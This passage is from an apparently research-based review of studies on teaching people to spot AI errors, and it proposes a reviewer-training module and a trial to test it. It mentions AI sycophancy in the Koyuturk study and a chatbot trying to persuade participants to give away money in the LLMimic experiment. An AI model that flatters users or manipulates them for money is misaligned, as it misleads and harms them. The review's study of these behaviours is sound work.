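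In both studies, everyone who received an inoculation then read a misleading article. As in the early *Bad News* trials, none of them were asked to judge sound material. The fall in general trust in AI is a specific reason to worry that the inoculation may have made people suspicious of everything AI produces.

### A lesson on hallucinations

Someone who understands how AI systems go wrong may still not check their output. In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Li, Liu and colleagues measured both understanding and checking in 19 high-school students who took a two-and-a-half-hour lesson during a University of Chicago summer course in June 2025.

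The lesson explained that a language model has a knowledge cut-off, the date when its training data ends. It also explained that a model writes by predicting likely words, so it can produce convincing references to articles that don't exist. The lesson also covered models that search the web, models' tendency to flatter users, and checking answers against other sources.

Before and after the lesson, the students did two tasks with any tools they liked, including chatbots the researchers provided. In the first, they answered questions about recent events, such as whether Beyoncé had come to Chicago on her latest tour. In the second, they found ten links to support one side of a debate. The researchers combined logs of what students did on the task page with students' descriptions of how they had worked.

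| Number of students (of 19) | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Could describe the knowledge cut-off | 1 | 16 |
| Could describe why models invent sources | 3 | 18 |
| Accepted an AI answer about recent events without checking it | 9 | 1 |
| Submitted at least one source that did not exist | 7 | 4 |

Students' understanding of both kinds of error improved greatly, but their behaviour improved clearly only on questions about recent events. Three of the four students who submitted non-existent sources after the lesson had just checked their answers in the other task. They knew that AI systems make things up, but they did not check again when the task changed.

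Students' knowledge had also been a poor predictor of their behaviour before the lesson. All 19 agreed at the start that language models can produce false information. But when the provided chatbot answered a question about recent events, they consulted another source only 26% of the time, although the chatbot was wrong 71% of the time. The one student who could describe the knowledge cut-off neither checked the chatbot's answers nor avoided using it, while 11 of the 18 who could not describe it did at least one of these.

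Li and colleagues think effort explains much of the difference between the tasks. Typing a question about Beyoncé into a search engine is as easy as typing it into a chatbot, while opening ten links is tedious. Several students said they used AI for the links because it was faster. One of them threw out the faulty links and asked for more until there were ten that worked.

The clearest change in behaviour may owe more to feedback than to the lecture. The class went over the answers to the first set of questions about recent events, so students found out when a chatbot had misled them, but nobody told them which of their links were fake. Four students said they had switched from a chatbot to a search engine because of the chatbot's wrong answers, and one explained, "Last time, LLM lied to me".

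Without a comparison group, the study cannot separate the two. The second set also had only two questions about recent events, compared with four in the first, so students had fewer chances to accept a wrong answer. In the other task, the number of students who submitted non-existent sources fell from seven to four, which could easily be chance, since four students stopped and one started. The students did the second round of tasks straight after the lesson, and the errors were the kinds they had just learned about.

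In the logs, students checked more often when the chatbot's answer included a caution. They checked 6 of the 10 answers in which it mentioned the limits of its knowledge or recommended checking, and 3 of the 16 it stated flatly. These numbers are tiny, and the questions that drew cautious replies may have differed in other ways. If the pattern is real, a warning about the answer on the screen works better than a warning about AI in general, but it would not help with errors that a model states confidently.

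### Practice with a machine that fails

The closest counterpart to inoculation's weakened dose is to let people rely on a machine, have it fail while little is at stake, and make sure they notice. Researchers tested this on automated systems well before chatbots existed. They were worried about omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't alert them, and commission errors, in which people follow the machine's advice even though it is wrong. Reviewers of AI work can make similar mistakes by overlooking something missing from a report or accepting a false claim in it.

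*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reported an experiment with 24 engineering students at the Berlin Institute of Technology. The students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life support system, which controlled things such as oxygen, pressure and temperature. When something broke, an automated aid normally raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking on gauges and graphs. They had already spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults without it.

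During training with the aid, all the students were told that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. It then worked perfectly for half of them and missed two of ten faults for the other half. The second group kept a record of every fault they noticed, and the experimenter reviewed it with them after each 20-minute unit so they could not overlook the aid's failures.

The test followed in the same session and lasted 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

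| | Warning only | Warning and two missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

Both groups had received the warning, so the experiment shows what experience adds to it. The difference at the first missed fault is very large, although the percentages come from only about ten people per group. By the second missed fault, the group that had only been warned had nearly caught up, apparently because seeing the aid fail once had taught them something the warning had not.

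The last row is evidence against general training. Students who had learned not to rely on the alarm were no better at questioning a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but paid no extra attention while the aid was silent. In both experiments, people became more careful only about the kind of failure they had experienced.

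This specificity also has an advantage, because someone who lost faith in the whole system after one missed alarm would waste effort checking functions that worked well. Bahner and colleagues therefore think it is good that people can trust one function and doubt another, and they recommend that training include failures of every main function. If AI errors work the same way, practice at spotting invented sources would not help reviewers catch overstated results, but it also would not make them distrust everything else.

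### How long one failure keeps people careful

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used a newer version of the simulation to study how long the effect of a failure lasts. The 88 participants, all engineering students, first had to learn to identify seven faults by hand and pass a test. The researchers told all of them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check it. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the experiment was wrong. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

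| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (about half an hour) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 (about two hours) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Overall, one earlier failure cut the share of people who followed the wrong advice from 20% to 5%, but among those who worked for two hours, the difference was only one person. The experiment was too small to show whether the protection faded, but it gives little direct evidence that people still made fewer errors after two hours.

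The evidence that they stayed more careful is better. In the two-hour groups, trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its starting level, but checking did not decline as trust recovered. Students who had seen the failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92% among the others, and the difference persisted throughout.

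This experiment is also the best available indication of the downsides of such training when the AI is right. Students who experienced an early failure checked correct diagnoses slightly more but did not take measurably longer to decide. The experiment did not compare how often the groups rejected correct diagnoses, so their false alarm rates are unknown.

Some students looked at the right information and still missed the error. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A reviewer who opens a citation's link, sees a paper and moves on without comparing the titles may be making the same mistake, even though a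 log would show that the reviewer had done the check.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research on both problems, concludes that experts as well as beginners follow faulty automated advice and that training or instructions cannot prevent this. The Berlin results are consistent with this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some students still made errors after seeing the aid fail. But they also show that experience can make errors less common, at least for a failure of the same kind. The review also finds that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and the Berlin students had two extra tasks to do at the same time.

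The effects would probably be smaller for reviewers of AI reports. The students knew how to do the aid's job themselves, had only a few possible faults to consider, and could see every relevant reading with a click. They also found out when a repair was wrong, because the alarm stayed red. A reviewer who approves a report with an invented source may never find out, and so miss the experience that made the students more careful.

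### Practice on AI-written text

People who read a lot of AI-written text might get better at judging it without any lesson. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Eroding the Truth-Default*, report such a learning effect from JudgeGPT, a website that shows visitors short news texts, some written by people and others by language models. Visitors use one slider to rate whether a text seems human-written or machine-written, and another to rate whether it seems legitimate or fake. The data cover 918 judgements by 154 people, or about six each.

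The learning effect concerns whether people can tell who wrote a text, not whether they can tell if it is true. On a slider from 0 (definitely human) to 1 (definitely machine), the average rating fell early in the session and then levelled off. Loth and colleagues interpret this as people getting better at detecting AI text, but a falling average means that people called more texts human-written. The ratings of human and AI texts would have to move apart to show learning, and over the whole data set they did not differ significantly.

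The trend could therefore be a change in response bias. It could also reflect who kept going, since there was no control group and some visitors may have rated more texts than others. People who said they were familiar with fake news identified authorship somewhat more accurately (a correlation of 0.35), but this doesn't show that practice made them better.

Better detection of AI authorship would not help reviewers much, because they usually know that an AI system wrote the work and need to find out whether it is correct.

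### What remains untested

The table shows how far each study with a detailed account of its method can answer the questions that matter for reviewer training.

| Study and training | Comparison group | Effect on sound material | Time from training to test | Were the errors of a new kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues: warning label | No warning | Ratings of correct answers unchanged | None, label on screen | No kind taught |
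| Tulin and colleagues: video on AI-made disinformation | No video | Genuine news apparently called fake more often | Minutes | No kind taught |
| Spearing and colleagues: inoculation against AI as a source | Same article, no inoculation | Not tested | About a minute, plus reading time | No |
| Li and colleagues: lesson on hallucinations | None | Not tested | Straight after the lesson | No |
| Bahner and colleagues: missed faults in training | Warning only | False alarms not reported | Up to 100 minutes | Yes, for the wrong diagnosis, where training did not help |
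| Reichenbach and colleagues: one wrong diagnosis | Warning only | Slightly more checking of correct diagnoses | Up to two hours | No |
| Loth and colleagues: repeated judgements | None | Not reported as a change in accuracy | During the session | No kind taught |

None of these studies taught people about several types of AI failure and then measured both the errors they caught and the false alarms they raised on realistic AI work. The two studies that most directly measured reactions to accurate material, one by Nahar and colleagues and the other by Tulin and colleagues, gave people warnings but didn't teach them how to find errors. The study closest to a course on AI errors had 19 students and no control group.

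Every test also took place on the day of the training, so these experiments cannot show how long the habit of checking a citation lasts. Misinformation researchers found that much of an inoculation's effect can disappear within about a week. Students in Chicago stopped applying the lesson consistently during the same afternoon's tasks.

There is least evidence on whether practice with one type of failure helps with another. Only the spacecraft experiments tested this, and they found no transfer in either direction. No study had people practise on one kind of language-model error, such as invented sources, and then tested them on another, such as an overstated result. The AI-written material was also short, from a single answer to an article of about 500 words, and much of it came from GPT-3.5 and other models that are now several generations old.

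Researchers have run many experiments on AI and false information. A meta-analysis announced in the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* combines 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. It covers misinformation produced with generative AI and ways to counter it, so it leaves open whether people can learn to catch mistakes in work they asked an AI system to do.

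## How could a training programme for reviewers be built and tested?

Several researchers and teachers have published plans for preparing people to deal with AI errors. Some have tested part of a plan, but none has shown that trained people catch more faults in realistic AI work without rejecting more of the work that is sound.

### Published proposals

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) sets out the fullest plan, a course with eight learning outcomes that range from understanding how AI systems work to choosing the right tool. The most useful outcome for reviewers is "trust calibration", which means deciding whether to accept each AI output, verify it or escalate it to a human expert. Learners practise by sorting tasks by risk, with a birthday poem as low risk and a legal contract clause as high risk.

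Komissarov expects learners to go through three phases. They start out impressed by AI, become disillusioned when it fails them in a way that matters, and finally learn when to trust it. The central claim is that instruction cannot replace the second phase. Komissarov compares telling students about hallucinations to McGuire's supportive arguments, which protected beliefs poorly. The comparison is loose, because McGuire's arguments gave reasons for a belief, while telling people that AI makes things up is closer to a warning. The spacecraft experiments support the claim better, but practice there helped only with the kind of failure students had experienced. This counts against Komissarov's hope that resistance will spread to problems the course did not cover.

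The evidence from the course itself is anecdotal. In autumn 2025, 57 students took an online programming course with an AI voice agent as co-instructor. One student let the AI design a whole application, which failed during a live demonstration. Afterwards, the student used AI code only for individual functions and wrote tests for it. Komissarov had no control group or validated measure of trust, and admits a possible bias towards noticing cases that fitted the theory.

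Komissarov also describes applying inoculation theory to AI distortion as, "to my knowledge", new. However, Shin (2024) had already applied the theory to false information from chatbots in *Misinformation and Inoculation*, and Spearing and colleagues had run experiments on it.

Gerges (2026), in *Inoculating students against AI-generated scientific misinformation*, proposes an exercise closer to a reviewer's job, in which students check the references in an AI-written summary, which may include invented citations or links to unrelated articles. Gerges recommends short exercises throughout a semester, each with a new example, instead of a single workshop, but reports no test of the idea. Loth and colleagues suggest that repeatedly judging AI-generated texts on their website could work as inoculation, but their data cannot show whether it does.

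Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, taught 20 people where a language model tends to fail. Participants said whether they would use the model for each of 20 multiple-choice questions, both before and after learning about its strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen of them became better at anticipating its failures (d = 0.88). The study had no control group, and some of the lessons backfired. On questions about moral scenarios, accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied descriptions of the model's weaknesses to the wrong questions. Participants were also deciding when to use AI, which is a different task from checking what it has written.

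*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes *LLMimic*, a role-play game without a villain in which players act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose the response that people would prefer, while a score shows how well they are learning. In an experiment with 274 people, some played the game and others watched a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then tried to persuade them to donate money, hand money over for no reason or book a particular hotel. Players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than people who watched the video (p = .045). Fan and colleagues did not test whether players could spot errors or whether the effect lasted.

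A course can also change how people work with AI without improving the result. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) gave 60 people either general advice on writing prompts or training on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with their users. Participants ranked items by usefulness for survival, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. After the sycophancy training, the AI was less likely to put a user's wrong choices in the same positions, but it repeated wrong choices about as often overall. The final rankings were no more accurate.

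### A 20-minute module for office staff

The following module is an untested worked example derived from the evidence. It is for office staff who receive one-page AI summaries of research papers and decide whether colleagues can use them. The staff can open the papers but don't know the subject.

The first step is to choose which AI failure types to teach. Stringham and colleagues use two figures to decide whether a weakness is worth teaching, and both work here with a small change. Coverage is the share of the system's errors that belong to one type. The error ratio is the number of wrong cases divided by the number of right ones. Suppose experts check 100 summaries and find 80 errors, of which 20 are links to papers that do not support the sentence citing them. If the summaries contain 400 links, this type has a coverage of 25% and an error ratio of 20 ÷ 380, or about 0.05. Stringham and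 colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5, but they note that a lower one makes sense when mistakes have serious consequences or the model is usually right.

An employer should choose the types from its own summaries. This example uses three that reviewers can find by comparing the summary with the paper:

| AI failure type | Example of a planted error | Checking action |
|---|---|---|
| Misdescribed source | A claim about sleep and memory links to a paper about sleep and diet | Open the link and find the passage that supports the claim |
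| Misplaced number | "Errors fell by 12%", when 12% is the share of participants who dropped out | Find the number in the paper and read what it measures |
| Overstated result | "Flexible hours reduce sick leave", when the paper found no reliable difference | Compare the claim with the paper's results and stated limitations |

Each type has one checking action because the Chicago students showed that people can understand an error and still not check for it. There is some evidence that checking helps. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people detected more hallucinations when they had web search results, but the researchers suspected reading the results took extra mental effort.

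The 20 minutes could run as follows:

- Minutes 0 to 3: staff decide whether to approve a summary with a planted error and then see what was wrong with it, because experiencing a failure seems to teach more than a warning.
- Minutes 3 to 8: the trainer explains the three failure types with obvious examples and demonstrates each check, so that staff know what to do as well as what to fear.
- Minutes 8 to 16: staff judge eight short excerpts, with the relevant page of the paper beside each one, and get feedback after every answer. The feedback covers sound excerpts too, because in the experiments by Leder and colleagues it mainly helped people recognise sound items.
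- Minutes 16 to 20: staff judge four new excerpts without feedback, because an immediate post-test seems to make a lesson last longer.

Every excerpt needs two versions, an AI-written passage that an expert has verified and a copy in which the trainer has planted one error. The software picks one version at random for each person, so topic and length do not reveal the answer. The video tests by Maertens and colleagues worked the same way. The number of manipulative posts varied from person to person, so participants could not work out the last answers by counting.

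Staff should also be able to escalate an excerpt, as in Komissarov's course, because some overstatements are visible only to someone who knows the subject. The trainer should add that a failed check is a reason to ask questions, not proof that the summary is wrong. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar reminder, that persuasive language does not make a claim false. When two language models were taught persuasion strategies, one became less accepting of true claims unless it also got the reminder. People's belief in true claims stayed the same with or without it, so the reminder is an easy precaution, but its benefit to people is unproven.

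Around day 10, staff take a five-minute booster that explains the three checks again with new examples, because in the video booster experiment a fresh explanation worked better than a repeat.

When the employer switches to a new AI model, experts should check a new batch of summaries and replace any examples that no longer match the new model's errors. In Stringham and colleagues' analysis of school maths problems, five kinds of problem met the cut-off for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one kind met it for GPT-4o, accounting for 11.2% of its errors, so most of a lesson written for GPT-3.5 would have been wasted on people reviewing GPT-4o's answers.

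### A trial that could show failure

The trial would randomly assign people to four groups:

- an untrained group, which spends 20 minutes on an unrelated task
- a warning-only group, which reads that AI summaries can contain errors and need checking
- a trained group, which takes the module
- a trained group that also takes the booster.

The warning-only group shows whether the module adds anything to a one-sentence warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used a similar comparison. Testing Komissarov's claim that experience teaches more than instruction would need a fifth group, which gets the explanations but no practice.

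Participants take a test right after the training and again 10, 30 and 90 days later, each time on summaries they have not seen before. Each later test has 12 summaries. Six are sound, three contain types of failure that the module taught, and three contain types it never mentions. For example, a summary with an untaught failure might leave out a paper's main limitation, or claim to cover ten papers when it used only eight. If trained people find more of the untaught failures than untrained people do, the training has transferred to new types of failure.

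Taking a test also trains people, so only a randomly chosen half of each group takes the immediate post-test, while the other half does something unrelated for four minutes. For the same reason, each person takes only one of the later tests. The day 10 test has to come before the booster, so the two trained groups count as one group at that point.

For each summary, the researchers record the decision, the time taken and the fault the person reports. Returning or escalating a sound summary counts as a false alarm, so nobody can score well by passing everything to an expert. The reported fault shows whether someone returned a faulty summary for the wrong reason. The researchers record the time because a small gain in hits may not be worth it if every review takes twice as long.

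The researchers should decide in advance how they will interpret the results after 30 days:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Trained people have more hits than warned people and no more false alarms | The module improved judgement |
| Hits and false alarms both rise, and *d′* does not change | The module only made people more suspicious |
| Trained people do no better than warned people | There is no sign that the module adds to a warning |
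| Trained people improve only on taught failure types | Each type needs its own lesson |
| Only people who took the immediate post-test improve | The lesson needs practice to last |

Half the summaries in these tests are faulty, which is probably far more than staff would see at work. A second trial could lower that share to test whether people stay careful when errors are rare. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* varied the share of false headlines in a similar way, setting it at 12.5%, 20% or 50%.

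Participants also need to learn which claims were false. According to *Debriefing works*, telling them only that some material was false is usually not enough, and researchers must correct each false claim. But corrections are also feedback, so they have to wait until a person's last test, which could be 90 days after the first planted error. The summaries should therefore cover harmless topics unrelated to the participants' work.

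### How many people the trial needs

To compare the averages of two equal groups, researchers can estimate the number of people needed in each group:

*n* = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The two constants come from standard tables, such as the one in *Statistical primer*. The first limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. The second gives the trial 80% power, which means it would miss a real effect of size *d* one time in five.

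The best available guesses for *d* come from Maertens and colleagues' video experiment, where the lesson's effect after 29 days was 0.23 and the memory booster added 0.21. The table also shows how many people to recruit if 48% drop out, as in their text experiment.

| What the trial should detect | *d* | People per group at the final test | People per group at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of training | 0.23 | 297 | 572 |
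| Extra effect of a booster | 0.21 | 356 | 685 |
| A booster effect half as large | 0.105 | 1,424 | 2,739 |

*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* notes that halving the expected effect quadruples the number of people needed. These guesses come from a lesson on emotional language, so a pilot study should check them before anyone pays for a full trial.

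With 685 people in each of the four groups, the 30-day test alone would need 2,740 people at the start. Testing separate participants at 10 and 90 days would bring the total to more than 7,000, assuming a third of people miss the day 10 test and dropout at 90 days is no worse than at 30. If that is too expensive, the researchers could run only the 30-day test, which would still test both the training and the booster.

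The 30-day test could also show whether taking the immediate post-test affects later scores. In each group of 356, 178 people would take the immediate post-test and 178 would not, which is enough to detect a difference of about 0.30 within a trained group. In Capewell and colleagues' video experiment, the difference after two days was about 0.41.

The groups in Guo and colleagues' experiment were too small to detect small effects reliably. They divided 749 people among five groups, about 150 each, which gave them 80% power only for effects of about 0.32 or more. Teaching people about persuasion strategies, along with the reminder, improved discernment by 0.15, which was not significant (p = .39). Reliably detecting an effect that small would take about 698 people per group, so the result does not show that the lesson failed.

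Most employers could not run such a trial alone. A company with 60 reviewers, half of them trained, could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.72, more than three times the size expected here. Several employers would have to pool their staff. They would also have to stop trained reviewers from passing the lesson on to untrained colleagues, for instance by training either everyone in an office or no one. This design would need even more participants, because people in the same office tend to work in similar ways.
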